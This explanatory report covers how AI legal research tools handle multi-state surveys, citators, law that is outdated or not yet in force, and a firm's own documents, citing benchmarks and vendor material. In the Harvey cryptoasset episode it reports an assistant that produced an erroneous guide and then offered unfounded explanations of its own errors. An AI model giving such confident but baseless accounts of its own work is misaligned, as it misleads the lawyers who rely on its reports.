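Vals AI's *CaseLaw v2* had more recent results on Canadian court cases in May 2026, but for general models rather than legal research tools. The best, Grok 4.3, scored 79 percent. Models often relied on general knowledge when instructed to use the document provided, which is how law from another jurisdiction can get into an answer even after a perfect search.

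### Surveys of many states

Some questions require an answer for every jurisdiction. A company that employs people across the country, for example, may want to know which states require it to pay out unused holiday. Lawyers call this kind of comparison a 50-state survey. According to LexisNexis' *Cut Multi-State Legal Research from Weeks to Minutes with Lexis+ AI®* (2025), such surveys can take days or weeks by hand, while its tool produces a complete one in minutes, as a chart with summaries and links. Westlaw sells a similar tool. Even as a rough draft, such a chart could save a lot of work.

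A single wrong row can make a survey unsafe to rely on. If the chart wrongly shows no rule for Nebraska, the company may break the law there, and the row will have no citation to check. If a tool gets each state right 98 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that all 50 rows are right is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent. At 99 percent per state, the chance is about 61 percent.

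The published results are well below that. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested the Westlaw and Lexis+ AI survey tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance. They compared the answers with tables that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling. They also tested STARA, a research system that some of them helped build. STARA records where each provision sits in a state's code, adds the definitions and cross-references that the provision depends on, and uses a language model to classify the provisions that pass a keyword filter.

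| Tool | Accuracy | Share of its "yes" answers that were right | Share of true "yes" answers it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after rechecking | 92% | 94% | 89% |

The two commercial tools had similar accuracy but made opposite kinds of errors. One question was whether a state offers an alternative way to calculate eligibility for workers whose wages fall short under the usual method. The Department listed 38 states that do. Westlaw's tool named 49, including all but one of the 38, so a lawyer using that list would still have to check nearly every state. Lexis+ AI named 19, of which 15 were on the Department's list. Its shorter list would be more dangerous because it left out 23 of the Department's states.

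When asked which states can deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, Westlaw's tool repeatedly and wrongly counted laws on deducting child support and laws on recovering overpaid unemployment benefits. Those laws use much the same wording but concern different debts. STARA made fewer mistakes of this kind but twice cited a provision from the wrong state.

The comparison isn't neutral, because STARA's developers ran it and rechecked all of STARA's apparent false alarms but only a sample of the other tools'. Of STARA's 181 apparent false alarms, 135 were real provisions that the Department had missed. In the sample, 5 of Westlaw's 47 and 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8 were also right. If Westlaw's rate held for all 596 of its apparent false alarms, its accuracy would rise by no more than about four points, so the ranking would probably stay the same. Lexis+ AI accepted 5,000 characters,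 but Westlaw's tool accepted only 300, so the researchers had to shorten the background to each question. The study also covers only one field of law.

The 135 omissions are a reason for caution about human surveys too. Nine of them came from the 31 questions about Michigan. A lawyer who checks an AI survey against an official table may change a correct row to an incorrect one.

The number of states in each query also matters. Afane and colleagues put 24 of the questions to Lexis+ AI twice, once as a full survey and once with three states at a time. Half of the answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66 to 83 percent, which implies that eight changes fixed an error and four introduced one. Twenty-four questions are too few to be conclusive, but smaller batches seem worth the extra effort for an important survey, even though 50 states would take 17 queries. Vals AI (2025) similarly found that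 scores averaged 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction.

In April 2026, librarians at the University of North Carolina asked newer versions of these tools for a 50-state survey on intentional infliction of emotional distress, a claim for outrageous conduct that causes severe suffering (UNC Law Library, *Coming Soon*, 2026). Protégé found no statutes or regulations for most states. Westlaw's AI tool returned results for more states and territories but had no entry for Mississippi, which Protégé included. Westlaw's older survey tool, which uses no generative AI, returned results for all fifty states, probably because it relies on the publisher's index tags to match different terms for the same idea. The librarians cautioned that more results aren't necessarily better.

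In most states, judges created the claim they asked about, so the law is in court opinions. A tool that surveys only statutes and regulations can truthfully report finding nothing in a state where people win such cases, and better software won't fix that. STARA had a milder version of this problem because it searched only statutes, and so missed rules on part-time work in Utah, Oregon and Nevada that are in regulations or agency policy. Before accepting a blank row, a lawyer needs to find out which kinds of law the tool searched for that state and then check the others.

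## Checking that the law found is still in force

A row in a 50-state survey can come from the right state and the right kind of law but still give a rule the state has dropped. Publishers keep overruled cases and old versions of statutes because lawyers need them for old disputes, so an assistant can retrieve them. In the 2024 tests by Magesh and colleagues, inapplicable authority contributed to 38 percent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers, 34 percent of Ask Practical Law AI's and 23 percent of Westlaw's. That category combines overruled cases with law from the wrong court, jurisdiction or statute, so the share due to outdated law alone is unknown.

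### How authority loses force

A reversal happens when a higher court rejects a lower court's ruling in the same lawsuit. In 2007 a federal appeals court held that the US broadcasting regulator's policy on "fleeting expletives", meaning isolated swear words on air, was arbitrary and capricious. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2009. In the tests, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research still described the policy as arbitrary and capricious.

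When a court overrules a decision in a later case, the old decision still settles the dispute between its own parties, but courts stop following its rule. This happened to *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in 2022.

Courts sometimes strike down only part of a law. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that one application of one subsection of the federal statute on supervision after prison was unconstitutional. Westlaw's product reported that the Tenth Circuit had found the whole statute unconstitutional, but that court had rejected the challenge before it.

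Legislatures amend and repeal statutes, and they can also undo judge-made rules. In *Freedom Mortgage v. Engel* (2021), New York's highest court ruled that lenders could reset the six-year deadline for suing on a mortgage by dropping a foreclosure suit. The state legislature ended that practice in December 2022, without any court overruling *Engel*.

New law can also be published before it takes effect. According to BCLP's *The FCA's Final Crypto Regime* (2026), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, published its final package of cryptoasset rules on June 30, 2026. The regime doesn't start until October 25, 2027. Until then, as Gherson's *UK crypto regulation* (2026) explains, the FCA's oversight is mostly limited to advertising and money laundering. For almost sixteen months, an assistant that ranks the newest official document first will tend to give the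 wrong answer about current law.

Guidance is the easiest to lose track of, because an agency can usually withdraw it by notice. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents at once in May 2025. Copies remain on law firms' websites, often with no sign that they have been withdrawn.

### What a citator does

A citator is a service that records how later decisions treated a case. The main American ones are Shepard's on Lexis, KeyCite on Westlaw and BCite on Bloomberg Law. Jenkins Law Library's *Federal Caselaw* lists three functions of a citator: tracing a case's history through the courts, showing whether later cases have overruled or limited it, and listing the cases and commentary that cite it.

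Software can find the citations in a new opinion fairly easily, but classifying them is harder because a judge may follow an earlier case, criticise it, overrule it or "distinguish" it (decline to apply it because the facts differ). Editors with legal training make many of these judgements at the long-established services, with help from software. The citator then summarises the results with a symbol. In KeyCite, a red flag means the case is no longer good law on at least one point, and a yellow flag means less serious negative treatment. Shepard's symbols include a red stop sign and a yellow triangle.

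Since 2018 Westlaw has also shown an orange warning on cases that relied on a decision later overruled, even if no court has criticised the newer case itself. This kind of warning is meant for cases such as *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which Lexis+ AI cited for the *Casey* test.

An assistant can use these signals at several stages. The search can remove flagged cases or rank them lower. The software can pass the flag to the model with the text, so that the answer can mention it. Or the product can show the symbol beside the link, as Harvey's LexisNexis source does, and leave the reader to judge what it means. Hiding a flagged citation after the model has written the sentence, as Westlaw's 2024 product may have done, is worse than doing nothing. A buyer should ask how a product uses the signals.

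The signal also takes time to change, because the court has to release its decision, the publisher has to add it and someone has to classify it. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit struck down the federal ban on gun possession by people under domestic violence restraining orders. When the researchers asked Ask Practical Law AI whether such people could be barred from buying a gun in that circuit, it answered yes, citing an article that reported the opposite. In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit, which made roughly the same answer correct. Just after that ruling, an assistant whose index was a week behind would have wrongly answered no, based on the Fifth Circuit's decision.

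### When the warning is on another case

Another question in the 2024 tests concerned traffic stops. Lexis+ AI answered that if a driver can't produce identification, police may search the places in the car where the driver could have hidden a wallet. It said that the court in *Arturo D.* had upheld such a search, and it cited *People v. Lopez*.

The California Supreme Court did allow these searches in *Arturo D.* in 2002, but it overruled that decision in *Lopez* in 2019. A lawyer who checked the cited case, *Lopez*, in a citator might have found no serious warning, because *Lopez* was good law. The warning would have appeared under *Arturo D.*, which the answer named without giving its citation. To catch the error, the lawyer had to look up *Arturo D.* separately or read *Lopez*.

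Lexis+ AI made the same kind of mistake about a Missouri law against unauthorised camping on state land. It presented the law as in force and cited *Byrd v. State*, the 2023 decision in which the Missouri Supreme Court struck it down.

A court that abandons a rule usually has to state it first, often clearly and at length, and that passage will closely match a question about the rule. The model may then receive the court's description of the old rule without the paragraph that rejects it. That may explain these mistakes, or the model may have had the right text and failed to use it. Ask Practical Law AI cited three articles in support of the *Casey* test, but all three discussed the end of *Casey*, and one had "Overturning of Roe" in its title.

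A warning can also make a lawyer discard a case that is still useful. Any citator should put a serious warning on *Discover Bank*, because federal law now overrides its rule on class action bans in arbitration agreements. But that override may not matter if a client's contract has no arbitration clause. The lawyer has to check the citator's report for which point the later court rejected.

### How accurate citators are

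In 2018 Paul Hellyer, a librarian at William & Mary Law School, published a comparison of the citators Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite. He examined 357 pairs of cases in which the later case cited the earlier one and at least one citator had labelled the treatment negative. All three labelled it negative in only 53 pairs, or 15 percent, as Ambrogi (2026) reports in *Filevine Takes On Shepard’s and KeyCite*.

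Hellyer also judged each citator's accuracy, counting a failure when it omitted a negative relationship, labelled it positive or neutral, or labelled it negative but described it incorrectly. The failure rates were 33 percent for Shepard's, 38 percent for KeyCite and 72 percent for BCite. He found some of the most serious errors in all three.

BCite's high failure rate probably accounts for much of the 85 percent disagreement among the three services. The study doesn't show that a third of the cases without a warning on Shepard's are bad law. Most citations are neutral or positive, and a citator that misses one negative decision may still flag the case because of another. The true failure rates could be higher, though, because Hellyer's method couldn't find negative treatment that all three services had missed.

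If Shepard's and KeyCite failed independently, both would fail on about 13 percent of such relationships (0.33 × 0.38). The real figure is probably higher, because both sets of editors find vague or indirect criticism hard to classify. Even so, a second citator seems worth the cost when a case turns on one authority. Niedringhaus (2019), reviewing the study in *Is it a “Good” Case?*, points out another of Hellyer's findings, that one misidentified relationship can lead to errors in others.

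The study is eight years old, and more recent comparisons are weaker evidence. LexisNexis' *Study Confirms Shepard's Delivers More Citation Research Analysis Than KeyCite* (2025) reports that Shepard's provided more analysis than KeyCite for the fifth year running. LexisNexis ran the comparison itself, and although a longer report can be more useful, it isn't evidence that the labels are right.

### Citators built with AI

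Filevine, which sells software for managing legal cases, announced an AI-built citator in June 2026 and began promoting it in September. A lawyer highlights a passage in an opinion, and the software checks whether later courts have undercut the rule in that passage. This directly addresses the *Discover Bank* problem, since an answer about one passage could separate the point that is no longer good law from those that still are. A companion tool checks a brief for invented citations, altered quotations and misdescribed cases.

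According to Ambrogi, Filevine's chief executive said that the tools perform as well as or better than the leading citators. John Rizner, the product manager who led the work, tested the older services by looking up *Freedom Mortgage v. Engel* and counting the reported opinions that treated it negatively. Westlaw listed 28 decisions and Lexis listed 13, with an overlap of about 41 percent.

Those numbers fit twelve shared decisions out of 29, which would mean that sixteen were only in Westlaw and one was only in Lexis. Rizner concluded that a firm with only one service might miss opinions found in the other, but on these figures almost all of the risk is to firms that have only Lexis. The test covers one case and doesn't show whether Westlaw's extra labels were correct or how accurate Filevine's citator is. A fair test would compare all the services on passages whose status experts had already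 settled.

Free Law Project's free, open-source citator was still unfinished in November 2026, when Hicks wrote that the organisation was testing it against a benchmark of good and bad law made with more than 80 volunteer legal experts. Harvey research that Hicks cites shows why a citator is needed, since even the strongest models sometimes wrote briefs that relied on decisions courts had set aside. Ambrogi lists vLex, Paxton, Descrybe and Midpage among the other companies that have built citators in recent years, each by a different method. An open benchmark would let buyers compare them.

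### The law on the date of the events

A citator mainly shows whether a case is good law today, but a dispute may depend on the law in force on an earlier date. US courts presume that a new statute doesn't apply to past conduct unless the legislature clearly provides otherwise. The statute as it stood in 2023 therefore usually governs a claim for wages earned that year.

Court decisions, by contrast, generally apply to other cases that are still open, even if the events happened before the ruling. One of the exceptions matters for *Arturo D.* The US Supreme Court held in *Davis v. United States* (2011) that courts should not exclude evidence that police found while reasonably relying on binding precedent. If a California officer searched a car for a driver's identification in 2016, a prosecutor might still have good reason to cite *Arturo D.*, while acknowledging that it has been overruled.

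| Authority | Status in December 2026 | Why the date matters |
|---|---|---|
| *Arturo D.* (California, 2002) | Overruled by *Lopez* in 2019 | It may still help to justify an earlier search |
| *Engel* (New York, 2021) | A 2022 statute overrides its rule on dropped foreclosure suits | The statute reaches many suits that lenders had already filed |
| FCA rule on the wording of risk warnings | Current version dates from October 8, 2025 | An earlier advertisement has to be judged by an earlier version |
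| The wider UK cryptoasset regime | Published but not yet in force | It matters for a business planning for late 2027 |

The FCA rule comes from *COBS 4.12A Promotion of restricted mass market investments*, a section of the FCA's rulebook that dates each provision separately. The duty to include a risk warning dates from February 2023, but the version that sets out the wording is from October 2025. A single date at the top of a web page would not show this difference.

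### Whether similarity search can represent time

de Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, argues that searching by similarity can't establish whether law is in force, however good the embeddings become. The paper comes from Brazil's Federal Senate and is mainly about legislation.

The argument is that a provision is in force on a given date if, by then, an official act has brought it into force and no later act has ended, suspended or replaced it. The provision's own text can't record what happened afterwards, just as *Arturo D.* can't mention *Lopez*. Similarity search, however, compares a question with text. Suppose a legislature raises a filing fee from $250 to $300 and changes nothing else. The two versions will have almost identical embeddings, so the search has no sound basis for preferring the one in force. De Martim calls this kind of failure "diachronic blindness".

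Finding the old text can be difficult too. An amending statute often gives only the new words, so someone has to apply the amendments in sequence to reconstruct the law as it stood on a past date. A database also needs to record both when each change took legal effect and when it entered the official record. If a legislature passes a law on March 10 that takes effect from February 1, advice given on March 1 could have been right under the law then on record but wrong under the law as it now applies to that day. A firm defending its earlier advice needs to be able to reconstruct both versions.

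The argument is convincing against a product that uses similarity alone. But a product can also store a start and end date for each version and use them as a hard filter. For a question about date d, it would keep only versions where start ≤ d < end, treating a missing end date as "still in force". The FCA's dated provisions supply part of what such a filter needs.

De Martim recommends this kind of solution, in which explicit records determine validity and a language model interprets the question and writes the reply. De Martim also makes the stronger claim that dates, document structure and records of official acts don't combine well when engineers add them separately to a system designed for something else. That may be true, but the paper doesn't compare existing systems, so it gives no evidence of how often commercial products fail this way.

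Version dates are also less useful for case law. A filter that removed *Arturo D.* as overruled would keep *Lopez*, which is valid but describes the old rule. The system would need to identify that passage in *Lopez* as describing a rule the court went on to reject. It would have even more difficulty with decisions that undermine an older case without naming it, and with statutes that conflict with an earlier one without repealing it. De Martim advises that software rely on an official ruling on such a conflict or flag it for a lawyer. That seems right, although a product that often flagged conflicts would give fewer direct answers.

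### A guide to UK cryptoasset promotions

On September 7, 2026, a user asked Harvey to write a guide to the UK rules on advertising cryptoassets. The user named the main legislation and FCA papers and told Harvey to flag anything uncertain. The user found numerous errors in the 58-page guide Harvey produced and posted a 15-page transcript of the exchange on LinkedIn. *The Harvey episode* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) includes an analysis of the transcript written by ChatGPT-5.6, which concluded that most of the user's substantive criticisms were correct.

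A second-hand analysis by another language model is not strong evidence, but several of the errors can be checked against other sources.

- The guide treated rule 4.12A.7R as the source of the prescribed risk warning. The FCA's text shows that this rule restricts incentives such as bonuses and free gifts. Rule 4.12A.10R requires the warning and 4.12A.11R sets out its wording.
- It included cryptoassets in the category of self-certified sophisticated investors, people who declare that they understand the risks. Mondaq's *Strengthening the financial promotion rules reprised* confirms that the FCA removed this category for direct offers of cryptoassets.
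- It got wrong who may approve another company's advertisements. The analysis states that crypto businesses with only an FCA registration can't do so. This is consistent with JD Supra's *UK FCA Webpage On The Use Of s.21 Approvers By Cryptoasset Firms*, which describes FCA-authorised firms as the approvers.

The analysis also lists errors about exemptions, criminal liability, current guidance and ongoing litigation. The transcript doesn't include the 58-page guide, so outside readers can't calculate its error rate.

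Harvey's replies accepted the criticisms and attributed the errors partly to putting comprehensiveness ahead of accuracy and following a pattern in its training data. These explanations aren't evidence of the cause, because a language model can generate a plausible account of a mistake without any record of how it happened. According to the same replies, the assistant couldn't identify the model it was running on. Establishing the cause would require Harvey's logs of the searches, the retrieved text and the model version. The investor category could have come from an outdated source, or from the rules for other high-risk investments, which do allow self-certification. The wrong rule number could have come from a misread source or been generated without one.

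### A procedure for each authority

1. Write down the dates that matter: when the events happened, when the court or client will use the answer and, for planning, when the client will act.
2. List every authority the answer relies on, including any that it names without a link. Look up each one in a citator.
3. Open the report behind any warning. Find the later decision and identify the point it rejected. If there is no warning, check the main cases that the authority itself relied on.
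4. Read enough of the opinion to see whether the court adopted the rule or was describing one it went on to reject. (Whether the case supports the exact statement is a further check.)
5. For a statute or regulation, get the version in force on the relevant date. Read the provisions on when it starts and which existing disputes it covers, and search for decisions that struck it down.
6. For guidance, go to the agency's own website and look for a withdrawal notice. Treat an old firm memo as a lead, because it may have no warning attached at all.
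7. Find out when the index and the citator were last updated, then search the court's or legislature's own site for anything newer.
8. If one authority could decide the case, check it in a second citator.
9. Record the version, the point relied on, the services used and the date of the check. Repeat the check on the day of filing.

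## Adding a firm's own research to the search

Citators cover published law, so nothing warns a lawyer when a colleague's old memo has gone out of date. Many firms are connecting such memos to their AI research tools anyway, along with briefs, model clauses, deal documents and past court filings. Most of these files sit in document management software, which stores a firm's documents and controls who may open them. iManage and NetDocuments are two of the best-known systems.

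### Ways of connecting the documents

The simplest way to add a firm's own research is to copy the documents into a project space, which suits a single lawsuit or company purchase. Harvey calls its version Vault, and its *Turn Days of Review Into Minutes* gives a limit of 100,000 documents per vault. LawSites (2026) reported in May that LexisNexis had expanded Protégé Vault to the same size, with links from its output to the exact passage or spreadsheet row. CoCounsel users can move documents in bulk with a tool called Syncly, which Thomson Reuters' *Differences between Knowledge Search and Syncly* recommends for a batch of 500 documents. The lawyer still has to pick the right space. According to Harvey's *Agentic Vault Search*, the software searches only the vaults the user has attached to the question, so it will miss a memo in any other vault.

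A live link leaves the documents where they are and searches them on request. Harvey's *iManage Search*, a help page for a feature in early access in mid-2026, describes an agent that plans several searches and runs them through iManage's own search system. The agent returns at most 50 documents. Harvey recommends it for tasks such as finding past limitation-of-liability clauses in contracts with European companies, and advises against using it to find every document that mentions a particular tax provision. It also can't find "unusually broad" clauses, because it needs keywords. Harvey says searches work better on documents stored in Vault.

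CoCounsel's Knowledge Search also leaves documents in place. It can search up to five sources at a time and chooses how best to query each one. Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Legal — July 2026 Releases* (2026) announced a link to Smokeball, a system for managing legal work, and said results from firm files would appear alongside Westlaw and Practical Law content. But an undated Thomson Reuters help page states that Knowledge Search does not connect to the US version of Westlaw. The help page may be out of date, but an American firm should ask whether one search covers both its own files and Westlaw. Thomson Reuters' *Integrations* also lists a connection to DeepJudge, which searches a firm's internal content from within CoCounsel's chat.

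A firm can also curate a collection. Harvey's *Introducing Vault Knowledge Bases* (2025) describes how administrators publish approved sets of templates, precedents and playbooks (a firm's preferred clauses and fallback positions). Colleagues can then query these without finding or uploading the files. LexisNexis' *Legal DMS / Legal Document Management System* offers a choice between connecting single documents and whole repositories. It adds descriptive labels (metadata) to help Protégé find relevant clauses and arguments.

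Harvey's newest source of firm experience is court records, through a link to PacerPro announced in August 2026. PacerPro captures state and federal court filings as they appear and organises them by the firm's own cases. If an opponent files a motion that could end a case, PacerPro supplies the motion with the earlier briefs and rulings, and Harvey can draw on the firm's past work to help answer it. *Harvey and PacerPro Announce Partnership To Connect Docket Data* (Ambrogi, 2026) takes this example from the companies and discloses that Ambrogi is a paid adviser to PacerPro.

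### What firm documents add

A firm's own documents contain information that a lawyer can't find in public law. An email or a marked-up draft may be the only record of the position the firm took the last time a hospital negotiated a services agreement, or of the fallback clause the client accepted. Past filings can show which arguments the firm made to a particular judge, how the other side replied and what the judge decided. Firm documents also contain the facts of the current case, such as the date an employee signed a contract.

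A shared memo also makes it less likely that two associates who answer the same client's question in different months will give different advice, and it saves the second associate from repeating the research. Harvey quotes a customer, the law firm Fischer, as saying that Vault cut review time on one deal by more than 80 percent. That is a vendor's testimonial, but finding an existing analysis is plausibly faster than writing a new one.

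### How firm documents mislead

A memo describes the law as it stood on the day its author finished the research. The date in the document management system may be later if someone has since fixed a typo or copied the file to a new folder.

Briefs are one-sided by design. A lawyer writing for an employer will lead with the cases that favour employers and explain away the others, and an assistant may repeat that argument as a neutral account of the law. The same firm may have argued the opposite for an employee a year later. The search could then return either brief, depending on whether the question uses the word "protect" or "restrict". PacerPro's link may help, because the lawyer can see whether the court accepted the argument.

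Advice letters depend on one client's facts. A firm may have advised that a clause was enforceable because the employee received a bonus for signing it. If the software splits the letter into passages and retrieves only the conclusion, the retrieved text omits the bonus and the advice looks general.

A search can return a draft instead of the final version, since the two can be almost identical. Peer to Peer (2026), the magazine of the International Legal Technology Association, warns that an AI tool can't detect that a firm has replaced its 2019 lease template, or that the third draft of a brief was the one filed in court. Harvey's help page says that its iManage search doesn't favour signed versions over marked-up drafts. It suggests asking the assistant to exclude documents with "DRAFT" in the title, which works only if lawyers name their files that way. iManage's *The AI data dilemma*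 gives an example of a less helpful file name, "Final_v2_USE_THIS.docx". It proposes linking all versions of a brief in a chain that ends with the most recently saved one. But a lawyer may keep editing a copy after filing the original, so the firm also needs to mark the version it filed.

Keeping track of document versions can make answers much more accurate. In *VersionRAG*, Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025) tested a system on 100 questions about 34 files of software documentation. The system identified each file's title and version number, linked successive versions and restricted the search to the right one. It answered 90 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 58 percent for ordinary retrieval. With the smallest of three language models, however, accuracy rose only from 47 to 55 percent. A law firm might also gain less, because software releases carry orderly version numbers,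 while two sides negotiating a contract may edit separate copies at the same time.

A firm also cannot rely on the model to detect conflicts between documents. In *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a benchmark of 983 business tasks, models detected them less than 45 percent of the time.

Two firms can buy the same product, ask the same question and get different answers. For example, one may have indexed a memo written before a change in the law, while the other indexed a client bulletin written after it. Neither firm could predict its answers from a public benchmark of the product, even a good one.

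### AI-written text in the firm's files

Some of the documents an assistant finds may be its own earlier work. Harvey (2025) advertises a two-way connection with iManage, through which users can save a document drafted in Harvey to a client's file, including as a new version of an existing document.

If a lawyer saves an AI-written memo without noticing a mistake in it, the assistant may later cite that memo as the firm's view when a colleague asks a related question. To the colleague, this would look like confirmation from another lawyer, even though no lawyer did the research. Harvey's export includes metadata and an audit trail, so a firm should check whether these identify the text as AI-drafted and whether the search can use that information. No public figures show how often this happens.

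Search software may even rank the AI-written memo above one written by a person. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 search models on 14 collections that paired human-written passages with AI-written versions of much the same meaning. The five models trained mainly on passages that people had marked as relevant to a question ranked the AI-written versions higher in nearly every collection. The researchers' explanation is that the passages people mark as relevant tend to be fluent and predictable, as AI-written text is, so the models learn to treat those qualities as signs of relevance.

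General-purpose embedding models gave mixed results. GTE favoured AI-written text in 13 of the 14 collections, while BCE favoured human-written text in 12. None of the collections came from a law firm. Buyers usually don't know which search model a product uses, so it's worth asking the vendor whether it has tested for this bias.

Recycled text is harder to spot when an AI tool writes in a firm's house style. LawSites (2025) reported that Protégé can match its writing style, tone and formatting to a firm's internal standards, which saves editing time. But lawyers have learned to trust the firm's layout and phrasing because, until recently, these meant that an associate had done the research and that a partner had probably checked it. An AI draft can now look the same without either step.

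Models may be similarly susceptible. When *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) presented 13 models with conflicting information from different kinds of source, 11 favored information from institutions over information from individuals. A label such as "approved firm memo" might influence a model in the same way, but this is an extrapolation because the study tested other kinds of source.

### Ranking a memo against a statute

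Lawyers write memos to answer questions, so a memo often matches a new question more closely than the statute does. A search that ranks by similarity alone will tend to put the memo first.

One remedy is to include authority in the score. *Legal-R1* (2026), a research system, chooses among past cases partly by relevance and partly by the authority of the court, with a setting that controls the balance. A firm's assistant could use the same idea for memos and statutes. A simple version would be:

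score = α × relevance + (1 − α) × authority

Suppose the memo scores 0.95 for relevance and 0.1 for authority, and the statute scores 0.70 and 1.0. If α is 0.8, the memo ranks higher, with 0.78 to the statute's 0.76. If α is 0.7, the statute ranks higher, with 0.79 to the memo's score of about 0.70. As with a bonus for the right jurisdiction, no single setting suits every question. If α is 0.5, a statute scoring only 0.3 for relevance would outrank the memo, with 0.65 to about 0.53.

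It seems safer to search public law and firm documents separately and give the model the best results from each. *LawCompass* (2026), another research system, labels every source as a statute, case, web page or uploaded document, and instructs the model to cite higher-ranking legal authorities first. The model then receives both the memo and the statute, each labeled by type.

An assistant can also follow a memo's citations to the law behind it. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark based on German public law exams, tests this approach with publishers' headnotes, following them to the statutes they cite. This is a sensible way to use a memo because its author may have found provisions that a search would miss. But a memo can't cite a statute passed after it was written, so the assistant must also search current law directly.

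### A Minnesota non-compete clause

Suppose a lawyer at a Minneapolis firm wrote a memo in 2021 concluding, correctly at the time, that employers can enforce reasonable non-compete clauses in Minnesota. These clauses restrict employees from working for a competitor after they leave. In 2023 the legislature passed section 181.988, which makes a non-compete clause between an employer and an employee "void and unenforceable". The statute, *Covenants Not to Compete Void in Employment Agreements*, makes exceptions for the sale of a business and for owners who are dissolving one. The ban also covers independent contractors. It doesn't cover confidentiality agreements or promises not to solicit the employer's customers.

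The section's text doesn't include the ban's start date, but a short history note at the end cites the 2023 act, which does. *Minnesota to Ban Covenants Not to Compete* (2023), which the law firm Saul Ewing published while the bill awaited the governor's signature, gives the date as July 1, 2023, and explains that the ban doesn't apply to earlier agreements. MNCPA, the state's society of accountants, also describes the ban as covering agreements signed on or after that date.

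The ban doesn't apply to an agreement that an employee signed in 2022, so Minnesota's older judge-made rules still govern it and the clause may be enforceable. A court will consider whether the clause protects a legitimate interest of the employer, whether it's broader than necessary and whether the employee received something in return. The 2021 memo is still useful here if the cases it relies on are still good law.

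For an agreement signed in 2024, the clause is void unless one of the exceptions applies, but the rest of the contract remains in effect. Choosing another state's law may not make the clause enforceable. An employee who mainly lives and works in Minnesota can cancel that choice and have Minnesota law govern the dispute if the employer required it as a condition of the job.

| Source | 2022 agreement | 2024 agreement |
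|---|---|---|
| Firm's 2021 memo | Explains the tests that courts apply | Wrong on the main question |
| Text of section 181.988 | Appears to void the clause, but doesn't apply | Voids the clause and sets the exceptions |
| Start date in the 2023 act | Excludes the agreement from the ban | Includes the agreement in the ban |
| Minnesota court decisions | Determine whether the clause is enforceable | Help to interpret the ban and its exceptions |
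| The signed contract | Supplies the date and the wording | Supplies the date and the wording |

An assistant would get the 2024 agreement wrong if it relied only on the memo, and the 2022 agreement wrong if it relied only on the text of the statute. If the employee signed in 2022 and the parties amended the contract in 2024, the assistant should flag the question of whether the amendment counts as a new agreement and leave it for someone to research.

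### Why a date on the memo isn't enough

Models can be bad at ignoring an outdated document, even when they know the current answer. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which the right answer to a question had changed, 100 of them in law. They took questions that a model answered correctly on its own and added one short, outdated statement with its year. They told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's own knowledge.

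On the legal questions, the outdated statement turned 20 percent of the smaller Llama model's correct answers into wrong ones, and 35 percent of the larger Llama's. For two Qwen models, the figures were 61 and 62 percent. The instruction to follow the document was partly responsible. On medical questions, removing the instruction cut the rate from 75 to 37 percent for the smaller Qwen model and from 66 to 30 percent for the smaller Llama. But a legal assistant needs some instruction of this kind, because it is sold as a tool that answers from the sources it retrieves.

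These were older models, and the test gave them only the outdated statement. A good assistant would probably retrieve the new statute too. But GPT-5.5, a newer model, did no better in medicine, where it abandoned 74 of its 83 correct answers.

A second experiment is more useful to a firm deciding how to label its memos. For 50 of the changes, Ahmed and colleagues showed the models the same old evidence twice, first with a question dated when the evidence was still valid and then with one dated when it wasn't. A model should have followed the evidence the first time and rejected it the second. When given only the dates, the larger Qwen model did both in 6 of the 50 cases and the larger Llama model in 7. When a sentence stated when the evidence stopped applying, Qwen did both in all 50 cases and Llama in 47.

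So labeling the Minnesota memo "2021" may help little. The label "Do not use for agreements signed on or after July 1, 2023" should help far more, at least with a capable model, since the smaller models improved much less.

No published test measures how often Harvey, Protégé or CoCounsel relies on an outdated memo or confuses a draft with a final version. Harvey advertises 96 percent accuracy for Vault, but that figure measures how well it extracts key terms from documents. Outsiders can't easily run their own tests. *Harvey's strategic evolution*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, admits that its two writers have never tried Harvey and points out that nobody can sign up to test it for $20 a month.

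### Setting up the collection

A firm first has to decide whether to curate a small collection or index everything. iManage argues against both extremes. It says an assistant searching decades of files could combine a winning brief with a filing that a judge rejected, while a "gold standards" collection soon goes out of date and forces lawyers to leave their work to consult it. iManage has an interest in the answer because it sells the system in which firms would otherwise keep everything. Its objection about interrupting work is also weaker when the assistant can query the collection from its usual question box, as Harvey's can. Its objection about upkeep is stronger. At 20 minutes each, reviewing 500 memos would take about 167 hours a year. No firm will review 100,000 documents a year, which would take more than 33,000 hours.

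Lawyers can search the whole archive for clauses, facts and past arguments, since an old document is often what they want. For statements about the law, the assistant should use a firm document only if someone has reviewed it.

Each document next needs labels showing at least its jurisdiction, author, status (such as draft, filed, signed or replaced) and the date on which the research ended. A brief's label should also show which side the firm represented and, if possible, whether the argument succeeded. AI-drafted text needs a separate label until a named lawyer has checked it.

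Software can do much of this work. Artificial Lawyer's *AI Is Accelerating* (2026) describes models trained only to identify a document's jurisdiction, so that a lawyer can ask for every share purchase agreement governed by the law of England and Wales. A person should still check a sample, because a wrong label can be worse than none. Ahmed and colleagues used dates to rank newer documents higher, which reduced the rate at which outdated text overturned correct answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. However, incorrect dates could push outdated documents up the ranking.

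Thomson Reuters is considering a similar order of precedence for CoCounsel's memory, which would carry information from one task to the next. In *Why legal agentic memory systems need a fiduciary standard*, Misra and Kapoor propose ranking a reviewed final version above an early draft and having a firm's knowledge managers approve what the system keeps. They describe the design as unfinished and were still building the tests for it when they wrote the paper.

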